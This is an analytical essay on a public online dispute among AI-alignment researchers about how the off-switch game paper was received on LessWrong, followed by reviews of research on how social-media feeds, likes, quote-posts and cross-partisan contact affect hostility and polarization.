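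LessWrong's readers were right that there was a proposal, because Russell was defending one in that debate. Hadfield-Menell made the weaker claim that uncertainty about goals helps, without claiming that it was enough. He quoted the strongest statement in the off-switch paper, that the right amount of uncertainty about goals leads to safer designs.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, thinks LessWrong readers confuse "this might help make AI go well" with "this is sufficient" all the time. He says anyone who posts the first claim will reliably get replies disputing the second. He had corrected so many such misreadings of Hadfield-Menell's work that they were part of why he went to work at Berkeley in 2017.

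### From an anecdote to academic norms

Before discussing his own paper, Hadfield-Menell told the story of the theorist who gave up on alignment after LessWrong commenters kept attacking his assumptions. Habryka asked for a link, but Hadfield-Menell refused because it would identify the man. Habryka guessed that the story was "largely misrepresentative". Nobody else could check the story, so Hadfield-Menell offered his own experience instead.

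He said that the community had misunderstood the purpose of his work and rejected it almost without thought. Habryka found this absurd, because LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about the idea, and he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. These figures don't refute the complaint, since the commenters could all have been attacking a claim that the paper doesn't make. Habryka partly accepted that this had happened. He called the paper itself "quite measured", and said people were responding to Russell, who was much better known and had been promoting the idea as the new framework for developing AI.

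Hadfield-Menell replied that he wasn't Russell. He said that for ten years people had come to his laboratory and approached him at workshops and conferences to convince him that his idea wasn't a solution, and that very few believed him when he said he agreed. Habryka asked whether he had ever explained this on LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell hadn't, because he expected a hostile reception there.

Hadfield-Menell then argued that, as a general rule in academic communities, a paper is fixed once it is written and who wrote it doesn't usually matter. Habryka said Hadfield-Menell had made this rule up. Much of the remaining argument was about how academics behave, including how common double-blind review is. In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Both men asked AI models to judge the dispute.

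Critch guessed that perhaps 25% of LessWrong's users shared Habryka's view that a paper's meaning depends on what its authors say elsewhere. Habryka guessed at least 95%, but nobody had any data on the question.

This argument was mostly unnecessary. The text of a paper is the best guide to what it claims, and Russell's talks and books are a good guide to what he wants people to do about it. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point on the third day, saying that if a company's publicists oversell a technical method, people should criticize the publicists and still judge the method by its own paper. Habryka replied that this made sense, but he still doubted that academics live up to it.

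They passed over a technical disagreement that looks like a crux. Hadfield-Menell said that LessWrong's thinkers assume an advanced AI must be perfectly rational and fully informed about its goal. He had told Yudkowsky that alignment probably can't be solved under those assumptions. So both men think a machine that is certain of its goal won't accept correction. They disagree about whether advanced AI has to end up with that certainty, which is close to the question Alexander had identified in 2022.

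Nobody pursued it. Hadfield-Menell called the assumption a pseudo-religious belief, which did not encourage anyone to defend it. Habryka said in a side comment that goal uncertainty was hard to measure in modern AI systems and mostly a confused concept. His objection was relevant and could have started a useful conversation.

### What came out of it

The best contribution came from Lawrence Chan, who had been a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Russell's group at Berkeley. Chan confirmed that Hadfield-Menell had been explaining his intention for years, and said he had heard the explanation himself several times since about 2017. He also found that Rohin Shah, another CHAI researcher, had written on LessWrong that the game was "not meant to be a blueprint" for an aligned AI, and had linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell called the game a definition. Chan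 took Shah's need to say this as a sign that many people thought otherwise.

Chan's evidence also went against Hadfield-Menell's claim that academics understood the idea and that the problem was almost entirely with LessWrong. Chan said that many people at CHAI had misunderstood it too. In a quick review of the group's own papers, he found that about seven treated it as a framework and three, including the one by Malik and colleagues, came closer to treating it as an algorithm. He thought peer reviewers outside the group had done embarrassingly badly. Some had attacked one paper for its weakness as an algorithm when it was meant as a framework.

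Chan didn't side with Habryka about the quality of LessWrong's discussion either. He guessed that the typical commenter either hadn't read the paper or had heard bad things about it first, and he partly blamed MIRI, which he said had handled it uncharitably. He also described Russell's public statements as unusual within CHAI. In an informal survey by another student there, two-thirds of respondents had agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell about the off switch. All of this is one insider's recollection, but he criticized his own group as well as both sides, and he pointed to documents that others could check.

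Habryka changed his mind on one point after the argument prompted him to talk to Daniel Filan, another former CHAI student, who showed him something he had missed in the off-switch paper. He then better understood what Hadfield-Menell meant by using the game as a standard for judging other proposals. He wrote that this use of the work had sadly received little attention and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake, though he hadn't decided whether the idea was any good. He also said that needing a conversation to understand the paper supported his view that papers don't stand on their own.

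The thread also gave a user called tutor vals a fairer opinion of CHAI. This reader had long thought slightly badly of the group because of Russell's public statements, but decided after reading Chan's explanations that it deserved a closer look. By then the group had largely dispersed, and Chan replied with a list of where his fellow students had gone, mostly to AI companies and other research organizations.

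One branch of the discussion went well throughout. Michael Cohen, a researcher who had designed a theoretical AI agent and proved that it would treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome, said that LessWrong had shown no curiosity about it. He also said that he didn't feel anyone had treated him rudely, and he linked to the work, so Habryka could look at it. Habryka suggested that the paper was too dense for most readers and said he might try to write a more approachable version. The platform and the complaint about LessWrong were the same as in the rest of the discussion, but neither man had to defend himself first.

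### What it cost

Hadfield-Menell began a new thread each day, and some of them opened with his account of the day before. On the third day, he wrote that Habryka had explicitly endorsed LessWrong's intentional misreading of his work. Habryka had actually said that he judges ideas by all the available evidence, including books, posts and conversations. That may be a bad way to read a paper, but he wasn't defending misreading one on purpose. Anyone who saw only the new thread would have read Hadfield-Menell's version first.

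Habryka asked Hadfield-Menell to stop misrepresenting people, and suggested that they each try to restate the other's view in a form the other would accept. This was the right test, but neither completed it. Hadfield-Menell instead explained the norms of his field, in what was probably his clearest post of the week.

Habryka spent over an hour on a reply in which he conceded that people had probably made a mistake about the paper, as Hadfield-Menell had been arguing. But his first point was that Hadfield-Menell had overstated how far academia follows its own norms. Hadfield-Menell had meant to describe only his own field, so he stopped reading there and told Habryka he wouldn't read the rest. Habryka told him he seemed like "a dick" and said he would only correct the record from then on.

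Other people got hurt as well. Hadfield-Menell had asked for questions or critiques. When tutor vals said the 2016 paper was about average for its time and of limited use for today's AI, Hadfield-Menell replied that the user wasn't a serious person. He later explained that he had found the user's earlier comments rude, and the user apologized for sounding dismissive. Hadfield-Menell also said he wouldn't want to put his students through an argument like this one, and that the experience affects whether he recommends LessWrong to them.

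### Two explanations

Hadfield-Menell thinks the misreading lasted because LessWrong's users defer to Yudkowsky, who worried that people would take the paper as a solution. He also thinks many of them lack the research training to see what a mathematical framework is for. Hadfield-Menell, then a graduate student, was easier to reach than Russell, so people who disagreed with Russell argued with him instead.

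Habryka's explanation is that people were reasonably responding to what Russell said, and that Hadfield-Menell never gave them another version. Habryka thinks a post on LessWrong would have gone well. In his experience, private arguments often go badly and writing in public helps.

The gap between academia and LessWrong extends beyond this dispute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that LessWrong offers fast, detailed discussion that traditional venues rarely provide, but that some established academics dismiss its users as overconfident amateurs. When David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual venues, their reasons included not knowing how to write the papers and already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Such researchers might well learn about a paper from its most famous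 author's talks.

Russell's statements can explain why people arrived with the wrong idea, but not why they kept it after Hadfield-Menell had corrected them in person. Deference to Yudkowsky might explain that, but peer reviewers seem to have made a similar mistake, and they presumably didn't defer to him. A simpler explanation for both groups is that machine learning papers usually present methods and this one contained an algorithm, so readers looked for a method and judged the paper as one.

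Hadfield-Menell also had some evidence that Russell's statements weren't the whole explanation. He quoted a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey, one of LessWrong's better-known responses, which cited a 2017 paper of his. Carey's introduction suggested that the earlier work hadn't considered robots with a mistaken model of human preferences, but the 2017 paper's abstract says that it did. That error comes from misreading a paper rather than from responding to a talk. However, this is a single example about a different point from the one in dispute, and he raised it late in a side branch that most readers probably never reached.

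Chan suggested that readers would have seen what the game was for if somebody had used it to analyze the alignment proposals LessWrong was already discussing. He estimated that this would have taken about 25 hours. Habryka similarly guessed that it would have taken 20 to 30 hours to write a post that drew the right kind of discussion. Chan had thought of writing something in 2022, but felt that the moment had passed.

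### What X contributed

None of the useful information was new. Chan had known for about eight years what Hadfield-Menell meant, and Shah had published it. Either source could have supported a clear post at any time, but nobody wrote one. The public quarrel led Chan to put his evidence together within days. It also reached tutor vals, who had no particular reason to look up the history of a Berkeley research group.

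Habryka's change of view is harder to credit to the platform. X gave him a reason to look again, but Filan explained the paper to him in a conversation elsewhere. When Habryka posted what he had learned on X, the person who most needed to hear it didn't read it. Chan, playing on Hadfield-Menell's opening charge against LessWrong, said that Twitter seemed "even more intentionally designed" to stop people with different commitments from having a good conversation.

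Hadfield-Menell also had a purpose that did require an audience. He said at the end that he'd had many arguments like this in private and wanted one in public so that other people would know what they were like. He succeeded in that. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who still posts on LessWrong, described a similar experience, and Habryka agreed that Yudkowsky's reply to Kulveit had been rude. However, showing in public that arguments with LessWrong are exhausting is a poor way to find out whether they have to be, and Hadfield-Menell was partly responsible for how exhausting this one was.

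Both men think that advanced AI could be dangerous and that alignment is a real problem, so their dispute offers little evidence about arguments with skeptics. They had read the same literature and had friends in common, and Chan could correct each of them without either doubting whose side he was on. A skeptic and a safety researcher might have no such person. They might also have fewer old grievances, since Hadfield-Menell's complaint came from having expected to be welcome.

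### The 27,000-word record

Many people told a LessWrong user that the exchange was informative but that they had missed important parts of it, because replies on X split into branches that are hard to follow. The user copied the exchange into a single 27,000-word post, which most people could read in about two hours. The post puts each reply under the remark it answers and moves short side conversations into footnotes. As with the copy of the 2019 Facebook thread, people who weren't there can now read the argument in order.

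The order matters here because much of the quarrel was about who had said what. A reader can compare Hadfield-Menell's summary of Habryka's position with Habryka's own words and see that they differ. The reader can also see the conciliatory reply that Hadfield-Menell skipped and judge whether its opening was as unpromising as he thought.

The record isn't neutral or complete. It appeared on the site whose fairness was in dispute, and the compiler chose which replies to keep, preferring arguments to statements of opinion. The compiler also left out an earlier day of argument, partly because Hadfield-Menell had made it deliberately provocative and its main example hadn't held up. This omission probably favored Hadfield-Menell.

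Habryka's most practical criticism was that Hadfield-Menell had never explained his view of the paper on LessWrong, where the people who misread it could find it. The post put that view there, in Hadfield-Menell's own words and with Chan's evidence, but a newcomer has to look for it among 27,000 words of argument about other things.

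## Do feeds and quote-posts reward hostility?

Lawrence Chan thought Twitter's design was partly to blame for the quarrel between Hadfield-Menell and Habryka. We can't tell from this quarrel alone whether he was right, because Hadfield-Menell had already been irritated for ten years. In much larger studies, mostly of posts about American party politics, researchers have measured which posts people share, how likes affect what people post next, and how a ranked feed differs from an unranked one.

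### Posts about the other side

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) studied which political posts people share. They collected 2,730,215 tweets and Facebook posts by American news organizations and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. In each post they counted the words that referred to liberals or conservatives, including politicians' names, and the words that expressed emotion. They estimated how each kind of word related to the number of shares, allowing for differences such as how many followers an account had.

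Each additional word about the opposing side in a post was associated with about 67% more shares, while words about the author's own side had no reliable association with sharing. Each negative word was associated with 14% more shares, and each positive word with 5% fewer. The association with words about the other side was stronger for politicians' posts (99% more shares per word) than for news organizations' posts (41%). On Facebook, these words also predicted more "angry" and "haha" reactions, as one would expect if readers enjoy seeing the other side mocked.

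However, the study counted references to opponents, which are not necessarily hostile. One of the most popular posts in the data, with 82,886 shares, was a liberal outlet's announcement that Donald Trump had been impeached. This was major news, and reporting it required naming him. In an argument about AI, a post that named Yann LeCun and carefully answered his point would count the same as one that mocked him.

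The results are also correlational, as Rathje and colleagues acknowledge. Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, argue more generally that the usual correlational statistics are poorly suited to such noisy data. Circumstances also matter. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines partisan posts from July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Joe Biden ended his campaign. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity with one's own side became much more important right after each event. Rathje and colleagues also mention earlier research in which the most widely shared science articles tended to be positive.

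### How a few hostile posts could fill a feed

A modest preference for sharing hostile posts can have a large effect if it repeats with each round of sharing. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about a new AI paper, 50 of them hostile, and readers share each hostile post four times and every other post once. The next readers then see 200 hostile copies and 950 others, so about 17% of the copies are hostile. If those readers share at the same rates, the following round contains 800 hostile copies and 950 others, and the hostile share rises to about 46%.

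These numbers are invented, and the result depends mainly on the factor of four. If hostile posts start as a fraction h of all posts and people share them r times as often as other posts, they make up h·rⁿ / (h·rⁿ + 1 − h) of the total after n rounds. The table uses h = 5% and other values of r. Two of these values come from Rathje and colleagues, who found 1.67 times as many shares for each extra word about the other side, and 2.32 times as many for posts that mentioned only the other side as for posts that mentioned only the poster's own side. Neither number measures hostility, so they only show the effect of a preference smaller than four.

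| Sharing rate of hostile posts, compared with others | Hostile share after one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 5% |
| 1.67 times | 8% | 13% |
| 2.32 times | 11% | 22% |
| 4 times | 17% | 46% |

The example also assumes that each round reaches new readers who like hostile posts as much as the last readers did. In practice, a joke about safety researchers will eventually have reached most of the people who find it funny, and they may not share it again. Ranking could speed up the spread by promoting posts people have already shared, or slow it down by favoring something else. The example also starts with a fixed number of hostile posts, although people may write more if the first ones do well.

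### What likes teach people to post

*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares have this effect. The researchers trained a program on 26,000 tweets to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then used it on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half of them had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court. The rest, who were generally less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

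When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. Brady and colleagues think this small effect could add up over time, especially for people with many followers. But they found it was weaker for people who had been tweeting longer, so it may not keep growing. A researcher who has argued about AI on X for ten years has probably already learned what their followers like.

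Two experiments, each with 120 participants, tested cause and effect more directly. On a simulated Twitter, participants chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes their choice received. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and the odds of choosing it rose by about 10% with each turn. However, participants had an incentive to collect as many likes as possible, while people who argue about AI risk presumably also care about being right.

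In the second experiment, some participants had an audience that preferred neutral tweets, and they learned to post those instead. Likes can therefore encourage restraint as well as outrage. *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* supports the broader idea that people learn from likes, since posting in four large datasets followed the pattern psychologists expect when people learn from rewards.

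People also copied what they saw around them. In the first experiment, some participants scrolled through 12 tweets, nine of them outraged, before making any choices. On their first turn, before they had received any likes, their odds of choosing the outraged tweet were about five to one. A newcomer to an AI argument may pick up its tone just as quickly. That is a problem for Bird Concept's plan to improve the discussion by bringing in careful people, unless enough of them arrive together to change what the audience rewards.

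### How angry other people seem

Readers may also see more anger than there is. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023) asked people who had tweeted about American politics to report, within 15 minutes of posting, how outraged and how happy they had felt while writing. Other people read the tweets and guessed the writers' feelings. The studies included 333 writers and 650 readers in total, according to PsyPost's *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets* (2023). Readers consistently overestimated outrage but not happiness, and the error was larger among those who spent more time learning about politics on social media.

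The researchers then showed other participants made-up feeds with either more outraged or more neutral tweets. Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023) reports that people who saw the outraged feed thought Twitter users in general were more outraged, mostly because of a few extreme tweets. They also considered new outraged tweets more appropriate for the platform. *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that a data-processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies, but the results held up after correction. In the reanalysis, people who saw the outraged feed judged outrage more appropriate, with a coefficient of 0.67.

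The comparison relies on tweet authors reporting their own feelings accurately, and someone who has just posted an angry tweet may not want to tell a researcher how angry they were. But some of the outrage is real. In *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging*, people reported feeling more outrage when they had used Twitter than when they hadn't. The difference was 0.19 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary).

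Goldenberg and Willer point out in *Amplification of emotion on social media* that people can express an emotion too strongly, and that readers can read too much into it and then overestimate how common it is in a group. A change in ranking would mainly help with the first problem. If Ben writes that Ana's argument "assumes what it sets out to prove", he may be making an ordinary logical point while she hears contempt. Onlookers who see three furious posts by skeptics may also conclude that skeptics in general are furious, even if most of them have posted nothing.

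### What a ranked feed shows

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed to find out what ranking adds. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking had chosen for each of 806 users. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

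The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the time-ordered ones. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own. The time-ordered feed already reflected people's choices about whom to follow, so these differences are in addition to any effect of those choices.

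Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the time-ordered feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the time-ordered feed. People may reply to provocative tweets that they would rather not have seen.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that ranked tweets by what users say they value. Anger and hostility fell, but mostly because the feed contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A safety researcher with such a feed might see fewer tweets from skeptics but just as many mocking them. A modified version, which chose the less hostile of two tweets that a user valued equally, greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own.

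The study is limited because it captured each person's feed at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also measured people's feelings right after they read each tweet, and those feelings may not last.

### Whether the feed changes how people feel about opponents

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, followed people for longer. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased judgments of political facts. It flagged any post with at least four. The extension changed nothing for three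 days. Then, for a week, it moved flagged posts down for some participants and added more of them for others. It removed no posts, so people could still find the demoted ones by scrolling far enough (Stanford University, 2025).

The day after the experiment, participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 points warmer than people with unchanged feeds (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), while those who saw more were 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of growing dislike between the American parties. People who saw more hostile posts also felt about 5 points angrier out of 100 while reading, but reports of anger over the whole week did not differ reliably.

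One half of the experiment cut exposure to hostile posts by about 91% and the other raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. The wide confidence intervals may explain this. Another possible explanation is that the added posts came from participants' own side, and a little extra hostility from allies may matter more than the same amount from opponents. If so, safety researchers may be more affected by other safety researchers' dunks than by the insults they receive.

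In an exploratory analysis by Piccardi and colleagues, posts flagged as hostile got no more engagement than moderate political posts, which counts against the idea that hostility increases engagement. Political posts in general did get more engagement than other posts. This would correspond to the row in the earlier example's table where hostile posts stay at 5%. The result can be true alongside that of Rathje and colleagues, who studied references to opponents by politicians and news outlets, whereas Piccardi and colleagues looked at everything in ordinary users' feeds and set a high bar for hostility. Ranking could also promote hostile posts simply because they are about politics.

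In a longer test of X's own ranking, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or time-ordered feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Turning ranking on moved some political opinions to the right, but turning it on or off did not noticeably change affective polarization. A combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations in both cases. Milli and colleagues mention an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram that also found no significant effect on affective polarization.

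These findings conflict less than they seem. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the hostile posts, whereas switching to another feed changes many things at once. For example, the ranked feed in the 2026 study also contained more entertainment, which could offset some of the anger. About 15% of participants didn't report keeping to their assigned feed most of the time, which would also hide small effects. Because Gauthier and colleagues sorted posts by political leaning and type of account, their main results don't show whether ranking made feeds more hostile.

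Their data do show how hard it is for an unpopular post to reach people. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the time-ordered feed, and three-quarters of the ranked posts had at least 174. Posts by news organizations made up about 27% of the time-ordered feed but 11% of the ranked feed, while the share from political activists was about 22% in the time-ordered feed and 27% in the ranked feed. A careful correction that gets 40 likes may never appear in most people's ranked feeds, even if nobody is hostile to its author.

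### Quote-posts

Many people think quote-posts are especially harmful. Eugen Rochko, who created Mastodon, deliberately left them out, according to *Design Example*, a page in the textbook *Social Media, Ethics, and Automation*. Mastodon has since added quote-posts. The page also cites the writer Katherine Cross, who argues that people who rush to defend a post can bring it more hostile attention.

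The belief that quote-posts make people less civil has much weaker research support than its popularity suggests. Bastian's *Quote Tweeting* reviewed more than 30 studies in January 2023, partly to correct the impression that hardly any existed. Reece (2025), a software developer and blogger, quotes Bastian's conclusion that the evidence is conflicting and that any effect "doesn't seem to be major". Reece thinks dunking is real but doubts that quote-posts make or break a platform.

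In one early comparison, *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016), quote-posts did slightly better than replies. Among political tweets that contained swear words, crowd workers judged 58% of quote-posts and 66% of replies to be insults to the person they answered. Because the sample included only tweets with swearing, these percentages don't show how often quote-posts in general are insults. In a separate comparison, quote-posts disagreed with the original tweet less often than replies did. But the workers often differed in their judgments because they saw the tweets without context. The quote feature was also new at the time, and people may use it differently now.

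*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) found that toxic tweets were about 65% more likely than other tweets to draw toxic replies. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022), an analysis of more than 85,300 conversations, found that the tone of the first reply to a toxic tweet was associated with the tone of the whole conversation. This fits the advice from LessWrong users to stay conciliatory when opponents are nasty, but a subject that makes people angry could explain the tone of both the first reply and the rest of the conversation.

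Quote-posts could still be harmful, and their main danger may be that they reach more people than replies do. Suppose 20% of replies and 10% of quote-posts are insulting, but ten times as many people see each quote-post. If people write equal numbers of both, readers will see insulting quote-posts five times as often as insulting replies. It is also hard to judge rare disasters from an average. If one mocking quote-post from a very large account drives a researcher off X, hundreds of polite ones won't make up for it.

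The evidence doesn't establish that quote-posts are more hostile than replies. It is plausible that they spread hostility further, but this needs a better test. A platform could randomly hide the quote button from some users for a month. Researchers could then compare how many hostile messages reached readers and whether people who had previously been targets posted more. They would also need to check whether the hostility had moved to replies or screenshots.

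### Applying the evidence to AI risk

Almost all these studies concern American party politics. Their results apply to arguments about AI only if the people arguing see their opponents as a group, roughly as Democrats see Republicans. Some plainly do, but parties have names, members and elections, and many people who argue about AI don't fit neatly into any camp. Researchers also often name each other for good reasons, so counting references to opponents would be an even worse measure of hostility than it is in politics.

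The audience would also have to reward hostility. A politician's followers are mostly supporters, but an AI researcher's followers may include colleagues, future employers and opponents who can recognize a bad argument. If they like careful posts, the experiments by Brady and colleagues suggest that researchers will learn to write more of them. But feed ranking also shows posts to strangers, who may know little about the subject and enjoy the fight.

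These findings apply to X today only if its current ranking works like the versions studied. The comparisons of ranked and time-ordered feeds date from 2023, and the reordering experiment dates from 2024. X has changed its ranking code since then, and the new version could promote more or less hostility than before.

Finally, people's feelings about opponents would have to respond similarly to hostile posts. Many Americans have identified with a party for decades, so their feelings may be hard to shift. Opinions about AI risk are newer, which could make a week of hostile posts more damaging. But many AI researchers know some of their opponents personally (Hadfield-Menell and Habryka had friends in common) and may be slower to believe the worst of them.

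Researchers could check much of this using the posts about AI that Brooks has already collected. They could have people label a sample as hostile or not, and as technical or not, then compare how widely each author's hostile and careful posts spread. Comparing posts by the same author would keep a few famous accounts from skewing the result. However, Brooks left out the biggest accounts, whose mocking quote-posts would spread furthest. Researchers could also use the extension that Piccardi and colleagues built to move posts that mock safety researchers or skeptics up or down in people's feeds, then ask those people how honest and competent each group seems.

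## Does meeting opponents online change minds or harden them?

Safety researchers who want to understand skeptics of AI risk could start by following some of them on X. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, tested this approach with political opponents. In October 2017 they surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and scored their policy opinions from liberal to conservative. A week later they offered a random selection $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side, but participants didn't know this when they accepted. Weekly quizzes, with further payments, checked whether they were reading the messages.

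Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points further right on a seven-point scale than Republicans who didn't, even though only 57% of those offered accepted. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also give a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer got a perfect score, and the calculation essentially attributes the whole group's shift to them. If people who read less carefully also shifted, 0.60 is too high.

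The study by Bail and colleagues is better evidence about people who read an argument than about people who take part in one. Participants couldn't ask a politician to explain a claim, and the politicians were writing for their own supporters. Politicians and commentators also tend to hold more extreme views than ordinary voters. The researchers couldn't establish why Republicans reacted as they did, and the cause may have been seeing more politics of any kind. A skeptic's follower who keeps seeing safety researchers' posts is in a similar position to the study's participants.

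The choice of messages may matter too. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts this result with a two-month experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side's outlets made people dislike that side less. The results are compatible because the Twitter experiment measured opinions and the Facebook one measured feelings.

### Three outcomes that look alike

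When people say that an argument "hardened" both sides, they could mean issue polarization, in which opinions move apart, or affective polarization, in which dislike grows even if opinions don't change. The argument may also have changed nothing. In all three cases, someone who reads only the posts will see two people who still disagree.

Averages can also hide changes in opinion. If half of a group of skeptics raise their estimates and the other half lower them by the same amount, the average stays the same while the group spreads out. A small study may miss a real change, so "no significant effect" is much more informative when the researchers can say how large an effect they would have detected.

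### Changing the feed

The best evidence that meeting opponents online neither changes minds nor hardens them comes from Facebook during the 2020 US election. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 users. For three months, about half of the users were shown fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Such posts made up 36.2% of what that half saw, compared with 53.7% for the rest. Researchers from Meta, which owns Facebook, took part, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

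Nyhan and colleagues then measured eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. None changed measurably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Their measure of extremity would also have detected opinions spreading out in both directions.

However, the participants saw few extra opposing arguments. Posts from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9% of the feed, or from about 55 to 71 a day. About 7% of a typical Facebook user's posts were about politics, so the 16 extra posts would have included roughly one political post a day, compared with the 24 that Bail and colleagues supplied. The experiment is good evidence that seeing fewer posts from like-minded sources doesn't soften people's views, but weaker evidence about what happens when people read a lot of their opponents' arguments.

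People also worked against the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw and a smaller share of posts from the other side. On Twitter, they can go further and block accounts. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* describes experiments in which automated accounts with a visible political leaning followed people, some of whom blocked accounts from the other party. A researcher on X who blocks every rude skeptic may get a calmer feed but no longer see any skeptics.

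A companion experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), gave Facebook and Instagram users time-ordered feeds. They saw more political content on both platforms and less incivility on Facebook, and spent much less time there. But Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* points out that years of ranked feeds may already have shaped people's views before such experiments began. In the 2023 experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the opinions that shifted under the ranked feed did not shift back when users returned to a time-ordered one. If that is typical, experiments that turn ranking off are a poor way to measure how it has already affected people's opinions.

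How people feel about the other side seems to depend more on the hostility of the posts they see than on which side wrote them. As the previous section described, Piccardi and colleagues changed people's warmth towards the other party by moving hostile posts up or down in their feeds.

### Talking to one opponent

Conversations have had better results. For *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023) built an app that paired Democrats with Republicans under gender-neutral false names. The app asked them to send 14 thoughtful replies about immigration or gun control over a week. A comparison group wrote an essay on the same subject, so both groups had thought about it.

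People who chatted became less polarized by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41) on an index that combined opinions and feelings. Opinions alone moderated by 0.19 standard deviations. Feelings alone improved by 0.14, which could be due to chance. People whose partners wrote politely, especially at the start, tended to change more, but the researchers didn't control how polite anyone was.

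The apparent effect was larger for Republicans (0.38) than for Democrats (0.09), though the difference could be due to chance. Republicans had also reacted more in the experiment by Bail and colleagues, but in the opposite direction. Perhaps the people most irritated by opponents' broadcasts also have the most to gain from talking to an opponent. This is speculative, because the evidence from the app is fragile. FORRT, a project that catalogs replications, lists a 2025 reanalysis by Lacko and Prošek that reproduced the numbers. But when the reanalysis used a different statistical method, an effect was more likely than no effect for only two of the results.

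De Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, paired 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute anonymous chats about immigration or redistribution, with each person's party and opinion visible throughout. Afterwards, sympathy for the other party's voters was 1.19 points higher on an 11-point scale than among people who had not yet chatted. Opinions did not change reliably. Two to three weeks later, the extra sympathy had gone, but participants were still more willing to talk politics with the other side.

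How much people warmed to the other side depended on what happened in the chat. In about half of the conversations, the partners expressed only agreement. In another 27%, they disagreed but tried to understand each other or find common ground, and they warmed about as much as those who only agreed. In the remaining 24%, they only disagreed, and their sympathy for the other side neither rose nor reliably fell.

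De Jong also found that stated opinions shifted before the chats began, when nobody had yet offered an argument. Conservatives who knew that their opponent would see their opinion gave one that was 0.37 points more moderate, on a five-point scale, than the one they had given privately a few days earlier. A researcher who sounds more reasonable in a reply to an opponent may likewise be avoiding a fight rather than changing their mind.

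In *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, Santoro and Broockman (2022) tested friendly contact separately from argument. They had Democrats and Republicans describe their idea of a perfect day on video calls with someone from the other party, but only some participants knew their partner's party. Those who knew ended up 9 degrees warmer towards the other party's voters on a 100-degree scale, but the difference was gone three months later.

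In a second experiment, some pairs had to explain what they liked about their own party or disliked about the other. Neither topic reliably made people warmer. People who praised their own party also felt less listened to than those who talked about a perfect day without knowing their partner's politics. Criticizing the other party did less damage than one might expect, and made people more likely to say that talking across party lines is important. Santoro and Broockman suggest that people may be more willing to discuss the parties' faults than their virtues.

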